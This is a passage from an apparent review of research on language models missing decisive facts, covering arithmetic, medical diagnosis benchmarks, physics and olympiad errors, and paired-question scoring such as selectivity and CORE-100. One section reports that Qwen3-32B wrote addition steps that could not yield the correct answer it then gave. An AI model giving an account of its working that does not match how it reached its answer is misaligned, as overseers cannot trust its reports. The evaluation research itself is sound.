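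That process does not directly raise the second probability. The two probabilities belong to different sentences, so the model can learn one without the other. It may then name the mayor when asked about Eastport but fail to say who Ana Ruiz is. BERT, the older model that avoids the curse, learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, not just the text before them.

The curse affects facts stored during training. If the sentence about the mayor is in the prompt, the model can use it in either direction, because both names are available when it answers. This limits the practical damage. Training data also usually presents well-known facts in both orders, which limits the damage further.

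### Rules supplied in the prompt

If a model fails because it does not use a rule, supplying the rule should help. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* by giving Llama-3.1-70B a procedure for checking whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. The procedure was to assume that the answer is yes, read the numbers from left to right, and change the answer to no on reaching one that is not positive.

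The procedure improved results on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew. The individual steps are no harder in a longer sequence, and a single negative number determines the answer. The researchers report no exact figures for this experiment, and Llama-3.1 dates from 2024, so the result is only modest evidence about current models.

They give much more detail about addition. Here the prompt contained the method taught in school: add the last digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, remove the digits just used, and repeat. For 95 + 17:

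| Step | Digits added | Carry in | Result | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 7 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 + 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | none left | 1 | 1 | 112 |

The models had to write out every step and then the sum. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, got 90% of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to zero. Making an error somewhere in 35 steps is a different kind of failure from missing one decisive fact.

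Qwen3-32B added five-digit numbers correctly 90 times, but wrote a correct set of steps for only 24 of those sums. Across all lengths, it removed the used digits properly more than 99.9% of the time but recorded the right carry in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always guessed the same value. When it added 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a zero at every step, and its steps lead to 100,000. It then gave the correct answer, 96,460, which it could not have reached by following those steps.

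The prompt with the rule still helped on longer inputs. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B scored 39% with it, 26% when asked for the sum alone and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way. Since the model rarely followed the rule correctly, some other feature of the prompt may explain the gain, such as having the model copy out the remaining digits at each step.

A correct answer to a geometry question is also weak evidence that a model followed the rule. Barman and colleagues gave models 500 yes-or-no questions, each with the rule needed to answer it, such as a test for whether three points lie on one line. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly, but only 17.6% of its responses had both a correct answer and valid working. Qwen3-32B showed almost no gap, with figures of 62.0% and 61.6%.

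### The largest size without an error

Average accuracy can hide failures on very small problems. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon. It is the largest size *n* for which a model correctly answers every possible problem of size *n* or smaller:

$$\text{ZEH} = \max\{\,n : \text{the model solves every problem of size} \le n\,\}$$

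Sato measured it for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The model had to answer immediately, without writing any steps or using a calculator.

| Task | Horizon | First failure | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | both numbers up to 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | 4 characters | 11000 | even | odd |
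| Are the parentheses balanced? | 10 characters | a nested string of 11 | no | yes |
| Fewest colors so that linked points differ | 4 points | 5 points joined by 4 links | 2 | 3 |

The parentheses error is the best example among these failures of missing a decisive fact. Every opening parenthesis needs a closing one, so a string of 11, an odd number, cannot be balanced, and there is no need to match the pairs to check. The multiplication error is more like a slip in a long calculation. GPT-5.2's answer was off by exactly 100, which suggests a mistake in carrying.

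The title makes the model sound worse than it was. A horizon of 126 in multiplication means that GPT-5.2 got all 126 × 126 = 15,876 products in that range right without writing down any working, which no ordinary person could do. The horizon of four for odd and even is much less impressive, because there are only 30 strings of 0s and 1s up to that length. Tokens may be part of the reason, though Sato did not test this. A model that receives several digits as one token must have learned which digits the token contains, as with the letters in "strawberry".

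Letting the model reason did not reliably prevent errors with parentheses. In January 2026, Sato tried a similar string in ChatGPT with GPT-5.2's reasoning mode on, and the model often wrongly judged the string to be balanced. Sato does not report the number of attempts.

Models with the same accuracy can have different horizons. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The horizon is also unstable, because one mistake on a small problem can lower it sharply. Rewording the prompt moved Qwen2.5-14B's horizon between 26 and 43. Qwen2.5-3B made no mistakes up to size 15 with one prompt but made one at size 13 with another, so a measured horizon holds only for the wording that Sato tested.

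## Medicine, physics and mathematics

Models also miss facts that change the answer in professional work. The most detailed tests of this are in medicine, because researchers can change one line of a patient's history and leave the rest unchanged.

### One line in a patient's history

*MedEinst*, published in January 2026, describes two versions of a case. In both, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast pulse, low blood oxygen and a family history of collapsed lung. In the first version, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another one. In the second, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The model in the example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

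The test has 5,383 pairs of cases, covering 49 diseases. The researchers started with 226,814 cases from DDXPlus, a public dataset of synthetic patients. They kept those in which the dataset's probabilities for the correct disease and its closest rival were less than 0.5% apart. A language model rewrote each case as a patient's own account, called the control case. It then made the "trap" case by replacing the finding that favored the original disease with one that points to the rival.

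GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the pairs, and a pair stayed in only if at least two of them agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Four physicians also checked a sample of 1,500 pairs to see whether both cases were plausible, the diagnoses appropriate and the edit small, and 96.1% passed every check.

These checks make it unlikely that many answers are plainly wrong, but they don't show that the altered cases are easy. A past clot makes an embolism more likely without ruling out a collapsed lung, and a doctor would order a scan before deciding. The physicians reviewed diagnoses someone else had supplied, and the paper reports no scores for physicians diagnosing the cases themselves.

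Other edits can change a diagnosis. *MamaBench* (2026), a later set of 217 pairs about mothers and children, also varies how severe the symptoms are, when they appear, and what other illnesses the patient has.

### The bias trap rate

The main measure in MedEinst is the bias trap rate. It covers only the pairs in which a model diagnosed the control case correctly, and it is the share of these in which the altered twin gets the old diagnosis:

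$$\text{bias trap rate} = \frac{\text{correct control cases whose twin gets the old diagnosis}}{\text{correct control cases}}$$

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 pairs of cases and gets 500 control cases right. On the twins of those 500, it repeats the old diagnosis 250 times, gives the correct new one 150 times and names a third disease 100 times. Its bias trap rate is 250/500, or 50%. It gets both cases right in 150 of the 1,000 pairs, or 15%.

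GPT-5's results were close to this. The table shows seven of the 17 systems tested. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how often a model that got the control case right also got the twin right.

| Model | Control case correct | Both correct | Bias trap rate | Twin correct, given a correct control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
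| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% | 16% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 21% |

The researchers conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable because they have learned the usual links between symptoms and diseases too well. The last column does not support this for GPT-5. When they got the control case right, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B got its twin right equally often. GPT-5 has a higher trap rate because most of its wrong answers were the old diagnosis, whereas the other two more often named a third disease, which is no better for the patient. Lingshu-7B had the lowest trap rate of all 17 systems, but it got only 15% of the control cases right, and a model that picked diseases at random would have an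 even lower trap rate.

The control cases were also hard. GPT-5 got 54% of them right, although *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that it scored 95.8% on MedQA, a set of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam. Some failures on the twins must therefore come from ordinary diagnostic difficulty. But even when GPT-5 got the control case right, it got the twin right only 29% of the time, so the edit seems to have caused many of its errors. In some pairs, the old diagnosis may still have been defensible.

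### Three ways to lose a finding

The researchers also examined the reasoning behind wrong answers from GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and sorted the errors into three kinds:

- **Blindness:** the model never mentions the decisive finding. In the chest-pain case, it would not mention the clot.
- **Underthinking:** the model mentions the finding but doesn't work out what follows from it. It might list the clot with the other findings and then diagnose a collapsed lung.
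- **Overthinking:** the model explains the finding away, sometimes with an invented mechanism. It might argue that the clot was old and had nothing to do with the pain.

For GPT-5, the shares were about 35%, 43% and 22%. The paper describes the last two as shares of only the errors in which the model mentioned the finding, but the three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all errors. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive finding in about two-thirds of its wrong answers, and reminding it to list every finding would not have been enough to correct those. GPT-5 itself sorted the errors, and human experts checked a subset.

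The researchers built a program, ECR-Agent, that helped somewhat. It makes Qwen3-32B list the findings, look up what distinguishes the candidate diseases, and mark down a disease when an expected finding is missing. The bias trap rate fell from 43% to 34%, and accuracy on control cases rose from 40% to 69%. Part of the gain came from 853 practice cases drawn from the same source as the test. Most of the gain was also in ordinary diagnosis. When ECR-Agent diagnosed a control case correctly, it got the twin right 35% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3-32B alone.

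Models also have trouble identifying which fact would change a diagnosis. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to make the smallest edit to a case that would change the answer. Only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. In another 385, the model's edit did not change the answer. Writing such an edit is probably harder than responding to one, so this is only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

Newer models can still miss a condition that the question states outright. One question in *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a test that uses patient records, asked about the second insulin entry "overall". Staff had not given that dose, and GPT-5.4 counted only doses that had been given, so it reported the amount from the third entry. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a type of error, so it doesn't show how often the error happens.

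### Missing answers and missing brains

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient details unchanged. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In one question, the original answer was "Reassurance". A model that knows the patient needs only reassurance should reject all the remaining options.

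All six models did worse on the changed questions. The two reasoning models lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama-3.3-70B lost the most, falling from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, though the paper's text and table differ on how much each lost.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. That standard is too strict, because choosing "none" requires enough confidence to reject every option, while choosing the best option only requires comparing them. People might find that harder too, but the study did not test any. The drops in score show that the models relied on seeing the correct answer among the options, but they are weaker evidence that the models missed a decisive fact about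 the patient.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether models notice a decisive fact. Its test, mARC-QA, has 100 questions in which a familiar medical pattern suggests the wrong answer. One patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that makes brain bleeds more likely, but has no brain. GPT-4o still answered that a brain bleed was possible because the patient's EEG, a recording of electrical activity in the brain, was abnormal. In response to a question about measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 described nonexistent cuffs for measuring it on the forehead.

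Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. The physicians' score is surprisingly low for questions that are supposed to require only basic clinical knowledge. They had two hours, or 72 seconds per question, so haste may explain some of their mistakes.

Some questions may also be faulty, since there were 20 that most of the physicians got wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that faulty questions would make a model's answers vary from run to run, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of the 20 and consistently wrong on eight. But a mistake in the answer key would also make a model look consistently wrong. The researchers reviewed the questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and the physicians clearly missed and found no systematic flaws.

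Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, so their scores say little about current systems.

### Outperforming physicians on hard cases

MAI-DxO, a system announced in October 2026, did far better than physicians on difficult diagnoses. Microsoft AI presented it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and check one another's conclusions. According to a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), it was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them. The report also gives scores for emergency cases, on which the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

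This is compatible with the MedEinst results, and not only because MedEinst tested older models. A model taking MedEinst has to answer from one fixed account, whereas MAI-DxO can ask for more information, so a missed finding matters less when a later test can reveal the mistake. A system that initially suspected a collapsed lung in the 22-year-old could order a scan, which would show that the lung was intact.

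The two tests also depend on different abilities. Broad knowledge helps greatly with the journal's cases, which cover far more of medicine than any one generalist sees. MedEinst covers 49 diseases, most of them fairly common, and success on it depends on responding to one changed detail.

An average score can also hide a specific weakness. If one case in ten contained a trap like those in MedEinst and a system got half of those cases wrong, its overall score would drop by only five points. MAI-DxO's results can't show whether it has this weakness, because its test cases aren't paired.

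The comparison with physicians also has limits. The same Korean report cites the news site TechCrunch's point that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, while hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and did not measure patient outcomes.

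### Physical laws outside their conditions

Physical laws hold only under certain conditions, and a model that has learned a law can still apply it where it doesn't hold. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 11,586 problems from training material for physics olympiads. Grok 4.2 did best, at 33.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6, at 28.1%. Trained students scored 48.5%, but that figure uses the best of two or three students' answers to each problem.

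The researchers then classified 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Misreads the setup, the diagram or a stated condition | 31% |
| Uses an unsuitable law, or a law outside its valid conditions | 25% |
| Makes an algebra, sign or formula error | 18% |
| Stops before finding everything the problem asks for | 13% |
| Draws a wrong geometric conclusion | 8% |
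| Makes an arithmetic, substitution or unit error | 6% |

(The shares add up to 101%. Rounding can't explain that in a sample of exactly 100, so at least one is slightly off.)

One of the errors involving a physical law shows how missing a basic principle differs from ordinary difficulty. The problem asks whether a country that lies entirely between 20° and 50° north could keep an unpowered satellite within its own airspace. Claude answered yes, assuming that the satellite could orbit within that band of latitudes. But gravity pulls a satellite toward the center of the Earth, so the plane of its orbit must pass through the center, and every orbit crosses the equator. This fact alone is enough to show that the answer is no.

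Claude also got the next part wrong, but for a different kind of reason. A satellite that circles the Earth once a day must stay within a 2° range of longitude above the equator, and the problem asks how far its orbit can depart from a circle. This departure is the eccentricity, *e*. The satellite speeds up and slows down along its orbit, so it drifts by about 2*e* radians to each side of its average position:

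$$4e = 2^\circ \approx 0.035 \text{ radians}, \qquad e \approx 0.0087$$

Claude set *e* itself equal to 0.035. To avoid this mistake, it needed to derive the factor of four, which takes real knowledge of orbits. A person who made the same mistake would not seem to have overlooked anything obvious.

The 25% in the table includes both kinds of error, so it is an upper limit on how many of the sampled answers misapplied a basic law. Some of the 31% might belong with it, since that category includes ignoring a stated condition. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. Claude read a radius of 18 cm as 18 m, which is a unit error by the researchers' definitions, but they list it as an example of an algebra error.

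Calculation may also matter more than the table suggests. When Xu and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python code on 400 of the problems, its score rose by 15 percentage points. Running code doesn't supply missing facts, such as that every orbit crosses the equator, so better calculation may explain the gain. However, the researchers favored problems with numerical answers for this experiment, so the gain would probably be smaller on the full set.

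### Proofs of the wrong statement

A similar mistake in mathematics is to prove something other than what the problem requires. In one olympiad problem, two cable-car companies each run *k* cars between *n*² stations on a mountain, and the task is to find the smallest *k* that guarantees that some pair of stations is linked by both companies. The correct answer is *n*² − *n* + 1. A model that answered 1 would have shown only that a shared link is possible, because two companies with one car each might not link the same stations.

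This problem comes from *ComBench*, in which Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging objects. Each model tried every problem four times. Of the 2,945 attempts that did not get full marks for the proof, 41.2% lacked the central idea and 20.0% had the "wrong mathematical target". The table shows five of the models.

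| Model | Attempts without full marks, out of 400 | Lacked the central idea | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 174 | 85 (49%) | 32 (18%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 203 | 120 (59%) | 29 (14%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 245 | 108 (44%) | 44 (18%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 271 | 107 (39%) | 42 (15%) |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 349 | 122 (35%) | 106 (30%) |

Missing the central idea is an ordinary failure, since finding that idea is what makes an olympiad problem hard. A wrong target can be a more basic failure, because the question states what to prove. But this category also includes proofs that reach an incorrect final value, which can happen even when the solver understood the question. GPT-5.5 had a wrong target in 32 of its 400 attempts, so it proved the wrong statement in at most 8% of them.

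These categories also depend on an automatic grader, because the researchers classified the errors using its critiques of the proofs. They checked 50 of the grader's scores by hand and fully agreed with 45, but that check did not cover the error categories.

Easier problems show more clearly whether a model lacks a rule or misuses it. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) manually classified the errors in 583 problems, from secondary-school to early undergraduate level, that Llama-3.3-70B got wrong. The model misremembered a theorem or formula in only 19 of them. The most common error, with 77 cases, was applying a theorem whose requirements were not met or mishandling its conclusion. In another 53, the model ignored a condition stated in the problem.

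Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, and newer models may make these errors less often. A prompt based on the classification reduced errors in models from three families. The prompt included instructions to check that every condition had been extracted from the problem and that the requirements of each theorem were met.

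## Testing with pairs of questions

Telling a model to check every condition may help it find the ones that matter, or it may just make the model more cautious. Either change would raise its score on a test where the cautious answer is always right. A program that always recommended driving would get a perfect score on car-wash questions, and its flaw would show only on a version where driving is the wrong answer, like the gift-card errand.

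### Selectivity and balanced accuracy

In each pair, one option respects the constraint and the other follows the salient cue. Li and colleagues measure how often a model chooses the constraint-respecting option, such as driving, in each version:

$$p_A = P(\text{constraint-respecting option} \mid \text{constraint applies})$$

$$p_R = P(\text{constraint-respecting option} \mid \text{constraint removed})$$

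The subscripts stand for "active" and "removed". A test made up only of trap questions measures $p_A$ and nothing else. A low $p_A$ means under-activation, or missing a constraint that applies. A high $p_R$ means over-activation, or acting on one that doesn't. Selectivity is the difference between the two:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model has a selectivity of 1 if it picks the option that respects the constraint whenever the constraint applies and never otherwise. The program that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a coin toss scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A model that got both versions of every question wrong would score −1. Medical researchers use the same formula to grade diagnostic tests, subtracting the share of healthy people who test positive from the share of ill people who do. A test that came back positive for everyone would detect every case but still score 0.

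Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

Subtracting this from the plain accuracy on trap questions, $p_A$, gives

$$p_A - \frac{1 + p_A - p_R}{2} = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2}$$

So plain accuracy is too high by half the difference between over-activation and under-activation. The scores agree if a model makes the two errors equally often, and plain accuracy is too low if the model misses constraints more often than it applies them needlessly.

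| Model | Over-activation ($p_R$) | Under-activation ($1 - p_A$) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.4% | 0% | 100% | 90.8% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 8.4% | 91.6% | 80.5% | 11.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it looks perfect on trap questions alone. But it also chose the constraint-respecting option 18.4% of the time when it didn't need to. For GPT-5.4, the two errors partly cancel, leaving a gap of (30.6 − 8.4) / 2 = 11.1 points.

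Two separate accuracies do not determine how many pairs a model gets fully right. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the possible range. With accuracies $A_0$ and $A_1$ on the two versions, the share of pairs with both answers right lies between

$$\max(0,\ A_0 + A_1 - 1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(A_0, A_1)$$

Here selectivity equals $A_0 + A_1 - 1$, which is the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong. When positive, it is therefore the smallest share of pairs that a model could have fully right. GPT-5.4 must have between 61.0% and 69.4% of pairs fully right. Going by its most common answers, it had 63%, near the bottom of the range because it got no pair entirely wrong.

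Selectivity also weights both errors equally, which may not suit the user. Driving to collect a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas walking to the car wash wastes the whole trip. DeepSeek-R1 over-activated 12.1% of the time and under-activated 3.6%, which gave it higher selectivity than Claude Opus 4.6. But if both kinds of question are equally common and missing a constraint is more than 1.75 times as bad as applying one needlessly, Claude's errors do less harm overall.

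### Earlier tests built from small edits

Linguists have long used pairs of words that differ by one sound to show which sound differences matter in a language. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to ten existing language tests in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts made small edits to the questions, usually ones that changed the right answer, and grouped each original with its edited versions into a contrast set. A model passed a set only if it got every version right. Models scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited questions than on the original tests. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, the model scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and it passed only 39.0% of the sets. Members of the team took four of the tests themselves, and their scores fell by at most 6.8 points. Gardner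 and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has one, because nobody can write every possible edit. In the same year, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, which introduced a method that combines simple tests of one ability with edits that shouldn't change the answer and edits that should change it in a known direction.

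### Building CORE-100

The pairs in the HOB benchmark often differ in more than the constraint. In one car-wash pair, the first version is about washing the car before a road trip, and the second is about collecting a friend's birthday gift. Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, to avoid this. In each scenario, a single edit changes one fact but not the goal or the options, and the two versions differ in length by at most two words. On average, the versions in a pair differ by 2.8 tokens in CORE-100 and 17.8 in HOB.

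Claude drafted the scenarios, and people decided which ones to keep. Five raters answered each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. A pair was kept only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the better option for each version, and that preference reversed between the two versions. Two auditors then compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

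Of 141 candidates, 41 were rejected. Six had debatable constraints. One of these depended on household bleach being unsuitable for a swimming pool, but it can be used in one. Another assumed that a jewelry store would not replace a watch battery, but many do. HOB's car-wash scenario also failed, even after a rewrite. One likely reason is that the car is needed because the goal is to wash it, so the constraint is hard to remove without changing the goal.

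Using people for this check matters because models tend to reject the questions that other models get wrong. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) shows this with sentence pairs that test grammar. Removing the pairs that a language model flagged as faulty raised the tested models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference.

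Li and colleagues preregistered the study, freezing their analysis plan and code on 10 July 2026 so that they could not choose an analysis to fit the results. They logged five later changes. One lowered the standard for how natural a question had to sound, from an average rating of 4 out of 5 to a minimum of 3. The versions without the constraint were rated less natural, averaging 3.3 to 3.6 across three rounds, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for those with it. Some over-activation may therefore resemble the "input distrust" seen with altered puzzles, in which a model treats an odd detail as a mistake.

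Each scenario has two further versions. One states the constraint outright, and the other adds an irrelevant clause of similar length. In July 2026, ten models answered each of the 400 prompts seven times, using their providers' default reasoning settings. They had to choose between two labeled options, whose order varied between scenarios.

This forced choice lets a simple program read the answer, so the test doesn't need an AI grader. It also rules out some good replies, such as asking whether the car is already at the car wash. All the scenarios are in English, so the results may not hold in other languages.

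### Results for ten models

The table ranks the models by balanced accuracy. Its last column gives the rank each model would have if only the trap questions counted.

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Rank on trap questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 | 93.8% | 2 (tied) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 | 92.2% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 | 91.3% | 2 (tied) |
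| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 | 90.8% | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 | 89.8% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 | 85.7% | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.652 | 82.6% | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 | 81.9% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 | 80.5% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 | 70.5% | 10 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 | 93.4% | – |

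Plain accuracy overestimated all ten models. They over-activated between 12% and 39% of the time, compared with 10% for the raters. When both versions count, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first to fourth, DeepSeek-R1 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 fell below two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The order of the top five is less certain, because they scored within about four points of one another and another 100 scenarios could easily rearrange them.

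Over-activation was also by far the more common error. Going by each model's most common answers, the ten models and 100 scenarios give 1,000 results. The model answered both versions correctly in 720 of them, over-activated in 216, and under-activated in 62. A test made up only of trap questions would have recorded only the 62 cases of under-activation.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of the models. It scored slightly higher than the human raters, even though the raters had an advantage because their own answers determined which scenarios were kept.

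The car-wash question is famous, which could also have affected the results. A model that had learned from it to recommend driving would do better on similar trap questions, but it would lose some of that advantage on the versions where driving is unnecessary. Paired scoring therefore reduces the benefit of contamination but does not remove it.

### Objects that have to be present

Most of the missed constraints came from one kind of scenario, in which an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. These make up 16 of the 100 scenarios but account for about 69% of the under-activation. When the constraint applied, the average model chose correctly 73% of the time in these scenarios, compared with 92% to nearly 100% in the other four kinds. The average model recommended driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires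 put on one's car.

The share of correct answers to these scenarios ranged from 28% for Llama 4 Scout to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 47%, GPT-OSS-120B 48%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 both 96%. There were only 16 scenarios, so a single one can change a model's score by about six points, but that is far too little to explain the gap between the best and worst models.

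A model that is cautious in general can still make this error. GPT-5.4 needlessly chose the option that respects the constraint in almost a third of its answers and never missed any of the other four kinds of constraint, but it still left the object behind about half the time.

Stating the constraint fixed most of the problem. Compared with adding an irrelevant clause, it raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, and by at most 7 for the others. With the constraint stated, every model was right at least 95% of the time. The clauses that stated the constraint never gave the action to take, so the models could work out what to do once they were given the constraint.

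### What repeated sampling adds

Asking each prompt seven times helps to distinguish systematic errors from random ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was right at least five times out of seven on 95.0% of the 400 prompts, and right all seven times on the same share. It never got a prompt wrong only once or twice, so asking again would rarely have corrected a mistake. DeepSeek V4 Pro was right at least five times on 96.5% of prompts but all seven times on only 91.8%, so taking the most common of several answers would remove some of its errors.

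Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first again when a prompt counts only if the model answers it correctly all seven times. Li and colleagues say this measure ranks the models in the same order as balanced accuracy, but their published figures for all 400 prompts do not match that order. The rankings differ because the constraint applies in three of the four versions of each scenario, so a score over all four favors a cautious model even if it requires consistent answers.

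More answers per question are also no substitute for more questions. Claude Opus 4.6's over-activation rate of 18.4% comes from 700 answers, but they cover only 100 scenarios, and its answers to any one scenario were nearly always the same. Treating all 700 as independent would make the standard error far too small:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.184 \times 0.816}{700}} \approx 0.015, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.184 \times 0.816}{100}} \approx 0.039$$

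The second figure is more accurate. Li and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole scenarios rather than single answers when they estimate uncertainty.

Repeated runs also need careful matching when the questions are hard. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses a score called the trap gap, which counts a failure on an altered problem only if the same model solved the original in the same run, and then averages over the runs. Like the bias trap rate in medicine, this separates the effect of the edit from ordinary difficulty. But the score ignores originals that the model got wrong, so a model that fails many ordinary problems because it treats them as traps could still have a low trap gap.

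### Prompts that seem to help

Li and colleagues used the pairs to test three commonly recommended prompts: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, and break the goal down into steps or resources. They tried each prompt on four models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1), for a total of 12 planned comparisons.

If none of the prompts had any effect, 12 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 46% of the time. The researchers therefore applied a stricter threshold, and only one comparison met it. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek-R1's selectivity by 0.041, a small gain for a model that was already among the best. Six of the other estimates were negative.

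GPT-5.4's results show how a test with only trap questions could miss a harmful effect. Listing the conditions raised its accuracy on trap questions by only 0.4 points, but raised over-activation by 4.9 points. That loss did not meet the stricter threshold either, so it may be chance. The study also could not rule out moderate benefits. For Claude Opus 4.6, the uncertainty range for the effect of listing conditions ran from a loss of 0.04 in selectivity to a gain of 0.10.

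A fourth prompt, which was not among the 12 comparisons, clearly made performance worse. It instructed the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was missing, and to check whether its answer would still work. DeepSeek-R1 then started to answer as if the constraint always applied. Its accuracy on trap questions barely changed, but its over-activation rose by 31 points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

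Listing conditions had looked much better on HOB, where it raised the share of all 500 questions that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in every run from 51.2% to 57.8%. But the gain came from the versions without the constraint, where the share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On the questions where a constraint applied, which the prompt was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

GPT-5.4's results are harder to dismiss, because the same prompt improved its scores on both kinds of HOB question, by 10.6 points on those with the constraint and 12.1 on those without it. The prompt brought no such benefit on CORE-100. The two tests differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, and Li and colleagues can't say which difference explains the conflicting results. CORE-100's pairs are better controlled, but HOB's free-form answers are closer to ordinary use.

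### Grading each version separately

Paired tests can still be graded incorrectly. When an AI model grades the answers, researchers often tell it what each question is meant to test. It is natural to reuse the same note, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", for both versions of a question, even though that constraint matters in only one of them.

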